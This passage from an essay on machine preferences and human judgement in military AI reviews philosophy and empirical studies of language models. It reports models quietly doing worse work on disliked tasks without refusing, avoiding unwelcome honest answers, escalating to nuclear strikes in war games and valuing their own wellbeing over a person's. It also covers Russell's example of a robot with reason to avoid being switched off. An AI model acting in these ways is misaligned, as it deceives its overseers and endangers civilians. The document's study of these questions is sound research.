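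Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Toronto, drew a related distinction between "reckoning" and judgement in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. His talk abstract *Reckoning and Judgment* describes reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and includes modern deep learning in it. Thomas Hobbes, to whom Haugeland traces the computational view of thought, used the same word in 1651 when he wrote that "Reasoning is but reckoning". The University of Toronto summarises what Smith means by judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action.

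Smith uses "judgement" more broadly than the economists do, to include holding one's beliefs accountable to the facts. Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes his example of a computer that copies a file to a USB stick. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file anyway, because it cannot distinguish the stick its user meant from whatever is in the slot. A system with judgement would know that its description might not match the thing it described, and would treat the thing as what mattered.

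If Smith is right, machines fall short in prediction as well as in values. They can estimate the chance that a car carries a bomb, but it does not matter to them whether the estimate is true. People can fail in the same way. The strike cell in Kabul followed the wrong white Corolla because its members, under pressure, did not distinguish the description from the car, though they were capable of doing so.

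Drossbucket also finds it hard to tell where Smith is describing a specific mechanism and where he is leaving room for a future theory. This makes it hard to say what a machine would have to do to show it had acquired judgement in his sense.

### Decisions that computers should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are tasks computers ought not to perform, whether or not they can. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed when some psychiatrists proposed using such programs for real treatment.

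Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement formed by living a human life. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum found the question obscene. A judge who sentences someone exercises authority over a fellow human being, and a computer would not gain that authority by learning everything the judge knew. Writing soon after the Vietnam War, Weizenbaum complained that officers who did not understand their computers had in effect let the computers choose which hamlets to bomb.

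Technical progress cannot refute this version, because Weizenbaum allows that the machine might be capable. He still has to explain which decisions people should make and why, and to accept the extra mistakes if a machine would have made fewer.

### Acting for no reason at all

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two objections to autonomous weapons that were meant to hold however much the technology improved. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a critical review on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, examines the objection that moral judgement cannot be codified. The three philosophers argue that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce it to a complete list of principles, which they say people cannot do. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that even the subtlest code of conduct would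 eventually give an answer that struck us as wrong.

Philosophical Disquisitions replies that nobody needs to write such a list, because a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of cases, or engineers might one day emulate a human brain. This weakens the premise about programming. For example, an algorithm that estimates a commander's threshold from her past strikes needs no written rule about how bad it is to kill a civilian. It may still go wrong in a case unlike those it learned from, which is close to McDowell's worry.

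Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other objection would apply even to a machine that always reached the right verdict. They argue that acting for a reason requires something like a belief or a desire, and that machines have neither, so a machine might spare a civilian but never because the civilian's life was worth sparing.

They support this with two human examples. A racist joins a just war to kill members of an ethnic group, but he attacks only lawful targets. A sociopath also obeys the rules, but he feels nothing about the people he kills. Many of us would be uneasy about sending either of them to war, which suggests that we care about soldiers' reasons as well as their conduct. Just war theory similarly requires that those who fight have the right intention. The three philosophers do not call for an absolute ban, and they accept that a machine's much better moral record could outweigh the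 objection.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins likewise hold that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. They acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a person kills a combatant.

Madock thinks that reasons matter much less than preventing harm. He imagines two countries that agree to settle a war by sending only robots into an area with no civilians. Nobody dies, so the war must be permissible, but he argues that Purves and his co-authors would have to forbid it because the robots do not act for the right reasons. This seems to stretch their argument too far. As Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, summarises it, the objection concerns machines "deciding matters of life and death", and Madock's robots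 only destroy one another. (Simpson himself considers the argument unsound.)

### People did not choose their preferences either

Human preferences also come from outside, so if a goal that comes from outside cannot be a real preference, soldiers have no real preferences either. Evolution gave people a fear of pain and an attachment to their children, and parents, schools and drill sergeants added much of the rest.

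Haugeland would answer that people can take responsibility for the values they received. A soldier brought up to obey can refuse to shoot prisoners, and may come to reject much of his upbringing. Asking whether an agent can take this responsibility is a better test than asking where its goals came from, but it leaves open whether a machine could pass. Language models already decline some of their users' requests. A defender of Haugeland could reply that the developer's training takes priority over the user's request. But the soldier's conscience was also shaped by his past, and Haugeland never quite explains why it is different in kind from a high-priority rule.

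The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots should be able to interpret blame and respond properly to it, since they will sometimes make mistakes. A robot that changed its behaviour when people blamed it would be doing part of what Haugeland meant by taking responsibility, but it would still have to work out when the blame was deserved.

Another reply does not depend on what machines are like inside. Evolution has no plans for anyone, but a drone's objectives serve the purposes of other people, such as its manufacturer and an army, and it is usually possible to identify them. This supports the claim that the ranking is human, but it does not settle whether anyone can fairly be held to account for the result.

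### Dennett and the missile

Many machines would have preferences under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them. We assume it is rational, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. For example, a person who cannot read a chess program's code can still assume it wants to win and predict that it will protect its queen.

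Similarly, a pilot trying to escape a heat-seeking missile releases a flare because she expects the missile to "want" the hottest object and to "believe" the flare is her engine. For Dennett, this description could be more than a figure of speech because it helps predict what the missile will do.

The obvious worry is that this view attributes preferences too readily. It implies that a thermostat prefers a room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case and thought it differed from a person only in degree. He also doubted that Haugeland's distinction between original and derivative intentionality is fundamental, since natural selection built human minds much as engineers build machines.

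Someone can accept Dennett's account and still deny that machines have real-world preferences, on the grounds that these require more than the account does. The missile's preference for hot objects lasts only as long as its task. A real-world preference would show up across many different tasks, including ones where nobody had asked for it. On this view, researchers can test whether a machine has preferences by studying its behaviour, and they have begun to run such experiments on language models.

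### Preferences about the means

A machine given only one goal still has to rank the ways of reaching it. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off, even though nobody told it to value its own survival.

In war, the means often determine who dies. Suppose an agent's only objective is to get a convoy to a besieged town. One route has a 90 per cent chance of success. The other has a 93 per cent chance but requires shelling a village, with four expected civilian deaths. The agent chooses the second route because the convoy is more likely to arrive.

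Let *V* be the value of the convoy's arrival and *d* the weight given to each civilian death. The route through the village has the higher expected value when 0.93*V* − 4*d* > 0.90*V*, which simplifies to *d* < 0.0075*V*. So this choice is right only if a civilian's life is worth less than 0.75 per cent of the convoy's arrival. The agent's designers may never have believed this, but they set *d* to zero when they left civilians out of the objective.

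The agent still lacks a real-world preference, because its preference for the village would disappear if the goal were removed. But the example weakens the conclusion that the ranking is human. People chose the goal, but nobody compared the convoy with the villagers. The ranking resulted from both the instruction people gave and the comparison they failed to make, and an officer who saw only the recommended route might not know there had been anything to weigh.

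### Weighing well without caring

An auctioneer can value a painting accurately without wanting to own it. A machine might likewise learn how bad people think various outcomes are, and apply those values correctly, without caring which outcome occurs. This is a serious problem for the argument, because people could then supply the values while a machine weighs the outcomes.

Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misreads the situation, so he picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time. A machine that cannot act for moral reasons picks one only 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier makes 200 such mistakes and the machine makes 50. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish mistakes about the facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision and genuine moral mistakes, and they concede that machines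 might make fewer of the first two. It would be hard to justify the soldier's 150 extra mistakes to their victims by pointing to his better reasons.

One response is that in practice machines will not weigh moral considerations well unless they care about them. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the place where thought becomes practical. On this view, someone who knows that cruelty is wrong but is unmoved by that knowledge is missing part of the judgement. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need for moral decisions. But that need may come from how human minds work, and a machine could perhaps reach the same answers in another way, as language models did when working out which kind of pen is meant in "the box was in the pen".

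A machine's indifference might even be an advantage. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who probably act for the right reasons but may not. Whether machines have a stake in the outcome is a separate question from whether it is good for a decision-maker to have none.

### Which version does the case for human judgement need?

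Suppose a targeting system had preferences about the real world. Whatever its orders, it preferred that cities stay intact, even if that meant more military casualties. Its commander would have more to judge than before, because she would want to know what else the system preferred and whether she agreed, rather than leave it to decide how much each outcome matters.

People can therefore make the moral case for human judgement whether or not machines have preferences. That case depends on something closer to Weizenbaum's claim that people should set the values by which force is used, even if a machine has values of its own. This is a moral claim, which experiments on machines cannot settle. The same is true of the claims that a ranking must come from someone to whom the outcomes matter and that a killing is worse if the killer has no reasons.

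The economists' forecast that human judgement will become more valuable depends on a more factual claim, that machines cannot supply judgement themselves. If machines bring their own rankings to a task, or fill in the parts of a ranking that people left out, then some of the judgement is no longer human, whether or not it ought to be. If Haugeland, Smith, and Purves and his co-authors are right, the economists' case is stronger, because these philosophers' arguments are meant to apply to future machines too. But forecasting the effect of the next generation of military systems does not require philosophers to agree about original intentionality.

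Much of the factual claim can be tested. Researchers can check whether a model ranks outcomes consistently across unrelated tasks, whether it gives up something else to get what it appears to prefer, and whether it detects when an order no longer serves its purpose. They could also try a version of Smith's USB trick by swapping a vehicle while it is hidden behind a building and seeing whether the system checks that it is still following the right one. These tests would show whether the rankings a machine acts on are the ones people gave it, but not whether anything matters to it the way it matters to a person.

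## Do today's AI models behave as if they had preferences?

Researchers usually test a language model for preferences by describing two states of the world and asking which it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as a reply. A single reply is weak evidence, so they repeat the question, vary the pairs and check whether one ranking could explain the answers.

### Turning choices into a scale

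In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to 23 language models, using 500 possible outcomes that ranged from the trivial, such as receiving a kayak, to the catastrophic, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured whichever came first.

They then fitted a random-utility model to the answers. Such a model assumes that the value a chooser places on an outcome varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. Each outcome *x* has a mean utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much the value varies. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

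*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts any number into a probability. Suppose the mean utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5. The square root is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time. If the means are equal, it should choose *x* half the time.

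If a model reliably picks a kayak over a horse, a horse over a cloud storage account, and the storage account over the kayak, no set of mean utilities can reproduce its choices. The researchers therefore counted such circles. They also tested whether the fitted utilities predicted answers they had left out of the fitting.

Larger models came closer to having a single ranking. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a circle. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

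These results don't fit well with the idea that a large model makes up each answer from scratch. But a consistent ranking doesn't establish a real-world preference, since an auctioneer can also value items consistently without wanting any of them.

### Ten lives for one

The best-known results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving different numbers of people from different groups, and fitted a curve for each group:

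*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* are constants that differ between groups. The researchers calculated how many lives in one group were worth one life in another by finding where the two groups' curves had the same height. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

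Mazeika and colleagues inferred these trades from many separate choices GPT-4o made, rather than putting the trades to it directly. They note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright.

The shape of the utility curve matters as much as the ratios. If a targeting system valued lives on a logarithmic curve, raising the expected civilian deaths from 100 to 1,000 would count no more than raising them from 1 to 10. A commander who gives each civilian death the same weight would count the additional 900 deaths as a hundred times worse than the additional 9.

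### When the question changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of nationalities came partly from the format of the question. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On the four-point scale, it had to lean towards one side, and it favoured some countries over others, much as in the earlier study. The five-point scale added a "no preference" option, which GPT-4o chose in every comparison.

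The two studies differ slightly in method, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates. The result also has two possible explanations. Developers train models to treat people equally, so "no preference" may be a trained reply that hides a leaning. Or the leaning may be so slight that it matters only when the model has to pick. Similarly, an interviewer who must choose between two equally good candidates might pick the taller one every time without believing that height makes a better employee.

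The forced choice may be the more realistic test for military use, because software that ranks targets has to put one first. Unless its designers allow ties, even a slight leaning will affect the order.

Khan and colleagues also found that small changes in format altered how five leading models answered opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible replies, or asked for a number instead of words. The shifts were often larger than the typical difference in opinion between countries. In a separate test with job applications, asking for reasons before a rating changed some ratings considerably.

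Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks and found that GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes stayed much the same in seven languages, with spelling mistakes, under different wordings, and in the middle of a long programming task. They did find that models sometimes chose "A" whatever it stood for, but they interpret this as a way to express indifference when there is no neutral option. A model that always answers "A" picks *x* every time *x* comes first and never when *x* comes second, which averages out at 50 per cent.

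Both sets of findings can be right. A ranking that runs from a kayak to an asteroid strike will look similar in any language because most pairs in it are far apart, but the close comparisons can still flip when someone rewords the question. In war, the decisions that most need judgement tend to be the close ones, such as whether a slightly better chance of hitting a target justifies a slightly higher risk to bystanders.

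Newer models do better on some tests of consistency. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows a method that economists use to value things without a market price, and asks models to vote on a tax to pay for work in a river basin. If the answers are meaningful, support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that price. For the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, support at $3,000 fell to zero and 8 per cent respectively.

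Models are less consistent when they estimate what somebody else wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, she should need $20 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers departed so far from this kind of arithmetic that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. A headquarters that used a model to estimate how much its commander values different outcomes could have the same problem, and its software might act on values that neither the commander nor anyone else holds.

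### From choosing to acting

A model can easily say that it would rather save one group than another, so a better test is whether the preference affects what the model does. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which compares ten models with 47 people, reports only a weak match between the values that models state and those they act on in everyday scenarios.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. In one experiment, the choice was between a short and a long version of the same job. Models chose the short version more often for tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in generally more capable models.

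In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid requests for ethical judgements and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The second tendency would be a serious fault in a staff assistant, because a commander needs to be told when a plan is failing, especially if she doesn't want to hear it. But the result may not carry over to staff work, because the questions came from a public website and an assistant given only one question has no alternative to choose.

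Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because training does not obviously reward them. For example, developers often reward models for completing dull tasks. However, these preferences are about what the model does, so a dislike of alphabetical sorting is not evidence of whether it would prefer a city to be spared or destroyed.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested preferences about the world more directly. They first had seven models rank outcomes, including lives saved in different countries, and found the rankings highly consistent. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had held back.

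Next they asked the same models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of three other language models then compared the entries without seeing the promises.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
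|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, compared with one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort, compared with no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

A win rate of 50 per cent means the change made no difference, and 51.2 per cent is too close to that to count as an improvement. So the models' work was no better when it would supposedly bring about something they had ranked high. A plea for effort did improve their work, so they were capable of doing better.

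The models may have had no reason to believe in the sponsor, but they were not simply ignoring that part of the prompt, because the same kind of promise did affect their work when the cause was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, and the entries were worse than usual even after the researchers removed outright refusals. If this carried over to military work, a model might do a job badly because the job resembled something harmful, and its users would not get a refusal to warn them.

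### Language models in war games

War games test preferences in a setting closer to war. Kenneth Payne of King's College London reports in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate when playing through simplified conflicts.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts. The experts played a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China, and the models simulated teams of players in the same game. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The results also depended on which model the researchers used.

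The simulated teams' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had the model write out a discussion between the players or simply state what the team would do. The simulations also failed to reflect the backgrounds and personal preferences of the players they were supposed to represent. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the studies are better evidence of how to run such a test than of what current models would do.

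Payne's own study used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, lasting 329 turns in total, as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. The study had no human comparison group.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only that model about the change.

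| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

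GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it showed restraint and lost every match against the other models. In games with a known final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of its matches. Even then it tried to limit the damage, for example by confining strikes to military targets. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war. Payne attributes both to the accident rule in his main text, although some of his footnotes record all-out war as the model's own choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

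### What the games measured

A move in a war game combines a judgement with a prediction. A leader may launch a strike because she values victory above the lives that will be lost, or because she wrongly expects the enemy to strike first. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour in strategic settings in general depends on both preferences and beliefs about other players, and that researchers seldom estimate the two together.

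GPT-5.2's restraint may have come partly from bad predictions, because it tended to predict that its opponents would be milder than they were. Payne still thinks values played a part, because the model sometimes identified that an opponent was exploiting its restraint and stayed restrained anyway. If Payne is right, this is one of the few cases in which a model kept to an apparent preference to its own disadvantage, though only a game was at stake.

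The rules also encouraged escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The prompts described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable, cunning and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that warning when it explained a nuclear threat. Experienced human players might also have escalated under these rules. There was no human group for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour was specific to the models.

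Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles when they swapped sides, so the descriptions of the leaders cannot fully explain their behaviour. That is a good argument that the models really differ, but a weaker one that any of them would favour nuclear weapons outside the game. The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, because the games with deadlines had different scenarios. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

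He worries that language models will help to select targets and assess the risk of escalation, though he points out that nobody proposes to let them make nuclear decisions. An officer who had seen GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have thought it was a cautious adviser.

### Preferences, role-play or training?

The models may have produced these results because they have real preferences about the world, because they were playing roles that the prompts suggested, or because training gave them habits of choice that fall short of preferences.

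Suppose the agent in the convoy example recommends the route that spares the village, although the convoy is then less likely to get through. If it has a real preference for sparing civilians, it should spare them in any role it is given and look after civilians in unrelated tasks too. If it is playing a role, it may spare the village as a legal adviser but shell it as a ruthless general. If it is following a habit left by training, it will usually spare the village, but an unfamiliar situation or further training could change that.

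**Real preferences** would most weaken the claim that people supply all the values, because a model would then bring its own values to each task and its users would have to find out what they were. The evidence for such preferences includes models' consistent rankings, the traces of those rankings inside the models, and their increasing consistency as models get larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also reported in August 2026 that AI agents had pursued aims nobody had assigned them. But an aim that arises during a task may disappear when the task ends, and Zhou and Ackerman found that what models ranked high did not motivate them even within a single task. The case for lasting preferences about the world is currently weak.

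**Role-play** clearly explains some of the results. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular American politician, its whole ranking changed. Its ranking as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its ranking as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its ranking as Donald Trump. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that models valued goods much more highly after researchers gave them the persona of someone who likes expensive options.

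On this explanation, a person does supply the model's values, but that person is whoever writes the prompt. A contractor who describes a planning assistant as "bold and decisive" may unintentionally change how it weighs civilian lives. He also can't rely on getting the values he describes. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer surveys as people from 15 countries would. Even with their better prompting method, the models' answers differed from real people's almost twice as much as answers from people in different countries differed from one another.

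Role-play can explain only part of this behaviour, because models also have leanings when nobody gives them a role, and different models given the same role behave differently. **Habits left by training** explain these leanings and differences better. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' rankings resemble one another, and suspect this is because the models learned from similar text. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they like, but he cannot prove this from outside the company.

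Retraining experiments provide more direct evidence. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes models that researchers retrained to take particular attitudes to financial risk. The fact that models can be retrained does not by itself rule out real preferences, since people's values also change with experience. But models' rankings also fail to motivate better work, and together these findings make habits of choice the most plausible explanation of how current models behave when nobody tells them what to value.

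If that is right, the values come from people only in the sense that they wrote the text, rated the answers and designed the training. No one decided that ten American lives should equal one Japanese life. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* concludes that, in finance, anyone who delegates decisions to a model also gives authority to the preferences behind its choices. The same holds for an armed force, even if "preferences" is too strong a word.

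A slight tendency can have large effects if a model makes many decisions. Suppose a planning system repeatedly chooses between two kinds of strike, one quicker and one safer for bystanders, and training has left it with a mean utility 0.2 higher for the quicker kind. If each utility has a variance of 0.5, the probability that it chooses the quicker strike is Φ(0.2), or about 58 per cent. An officer who looked at a few recommendations would notice nothing odd. Over 1,000 decisions, though, the system would recommend the quicker strike about 579 times, compared with 500 if it had been indifferent, a difference that nobody in the chain of command would have chosen.

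## Is a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome better or worse?

If machines have no preferences about the world, an autonomous weapon would feel no fear for itself, no hatred of the enemy and no pity for anyone. Some roboticists and officers count this as an advantage, because fear and hatred lead soldiers to commit crimes. Their opponents reply that pity and doubt prevent crimes, and that an army that relied on such weapons would lose these too.

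### The case for a calm machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is the best-known defender of the view that a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome is better. He told the New York Times in 2008 that his hypothesis was that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can", and he made the case at length in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). According to Pfaff's summary in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (2020), Arkin argues that robots often have a better picture of their surroundings, and that they don't act out of self-preservation, fear, anger, revenge or misplaced loyalty.

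Arkin drew on a 2006 survey in which a US Army mental health team questioned more than 1,300 soldiers and almost 450 marines in Iraq. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that troops should treat all of them as insurgents. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Of the soldiers, 55 per cent said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, as did 40 per cent of the marines. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

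The link with anger supports Arkin's diagnosis. But the survey mostly measured attitudes, and much of the mistreatment had little to do with choosing targets. The survey is evidence of how badly soldiers can behave under strain, and comparing them with robots would require other evidence.

A robot can also wait longer before firing. Suppose four soldiers guard a checkpoint and a car with four people in it fails to slow down. If the soldiers weigh their own lives equally with the lives in the car, then *B* equals *C*, and they should fire once they think the car is more likely than not to carry a bomb. If the army replaces them with a robot that it values a tenth as much as the four soldiers, the threshold *C*/(*B* + *C*) rises to 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. But this gain comes from removing people from the checkpoint, so a soldier controlling the robot from a kilometre away could wait just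 as long.

### The ethical governor

The US Army gave Arkin $300,000 over three years for a project he proposed in 2006. According to Communications of the ACM, he would first ask soldiers, roboticists and policymakers what they thought of lethal robots, then design a system, then build and test a prototype. The best-known part is the ethical governor, named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

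1. The robot's sensors classify a possible target and attach a level of certainty to the result. If this falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.
2. The governor turns the sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and some from the rules for that mission. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. If an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, it calls for friendly troops to take him prisoner.
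4. If nothing forbids the attack, the governor checks whether the rules for the mission require it. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
5. The governor then works through the weapons on board, starting with the most effective, and looks for the release point that would do the least damage. A table sets how much collateral damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. If every option exceeds the limit, the robot holds fire.

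Arkin and his colleagues tried this in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the software treated the cemetery as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a point from which a 500-pound bomb would damage neither building but might kill whoever was in the taxi.

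The designers had already made the important judgement about the taxi. In the figures they invented for the test, the bomb was 90 per cent effective against a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile was only 20 per cent effective but endangered civilians within 20 feet. The program considered the bomb first, and would have considered a less effective weapon only if the harm had exceeded the limit in the table. So the designers had decided that a death in the taxi counted as "low" collateral damage, and that a convoy of fairly low priority justified it.

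The simulated drone also correctly identified what it saw. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification in the fog of war was a major assumption of their research, and most of the promised benefit depends on it.

FoAM's *robot ethics*, a page from an arts network, reproduces the abstract of a longer report by Arkin, which also proposes "affective functions" that adapt the robot's behaviour after an unethical act. In the version that he and a colleague later simulated, a measure of guilt rose when an attack did more harm than expected, and the robot progressively lost the use of its weapons. Arkin was arguing for dispassionate machines, so this design suggests that even he thought a fighter who felt nothing after a mistake would lack something useful.

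Communications of the ACM doubted that the Pentagon would ever use Arkin's system, and no armed force has announced using it. Meanwhile, armies have begun to use autonomous weapons without anything so elaborate. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine in 2024, probably the first people to die in this way. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. On that description, the restraint lies in choosing the area, and the drones have no way to spare someone who surrenders.

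### Refusing an order

The human rights lawyer Kenneth Roth, in *AI weapons systems are already here*, gives the example of the Egyptian uprising of 2011. President Hosni Mubarak fell after the army made clear it would not fire on the protesters. Roth writes that killer robots "would have had no such qualms", and with them Mubarak might have stayed in power.

In principle, an ethical governor would also refuse, if its prohibitions covered firing on peaceful crowds. The campaign group Human Rights Watch doubts that autonomous weapons could reliably distinguish peaceful from violent protesters. Even a robot that could would be following a rule that people can change. Arkin's design requires two keys to alter the laws of war in the robot's memory. A president who wanted robots to fire on a crowd would therefore need the help of whoever held the keys, whereas a president who relied on conscripts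 would need thousands of them to cooperate.

Human refusal isn't reliable either. In August 2013, soldiers backed up the Egyptian police as they cleared a protest camp in Cairo and killed more than 800 people. The generals had their own interests in 2011 too, since many did not want Mubarak's son to succeed him. People with a stake in the outcome may refuse or carry out an order for selfish reasons.

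### Mercy

Sparing an enemy who surrenders is a legal duty, and Arkin's governor has a rule for it, but the rule helps only if the weapon can recognise a surrender. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who warns that after launch a combatant may surrender, civilians may enter the area, or something unforeseen may happen.

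Mercy goes further, because it spares someone the law allows a soldier to kill. The poet Robert Graves, who served in the First World War, once had a bathing German in his sights. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. The German had a chance of being spared that a machine would not have given him, but it depended on which soldier held the rifle.

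Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, cite Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur, who objected that the target of an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the humanity of the enemy. Heyns thought this mattered even if the appeal would have failed. His objection is about dignity, so a lower rate of wrongful killings would not answer it.

### Cold violence

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and fear lead soldiers to murder innocent people. But they argue that defenders of autonomous weapons overlook atrocities in which people kill methodically and with little feeling. Their examples include the Nazi camps and the Boer War, in which British forces measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. They say explicitly that they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

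Renic and Schwarz explain how ordinary people take part in such killing through three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973. Authorisation lets people hand responsibility to whoever gave the order. Routinisation reduces their part to a technical task, with few occasions for moral questions to come up. Dehumanisation turns the victims into a category. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three, because operators will defer to the machine's apparent authority, focus on one small step and treat people as statistical patterns.

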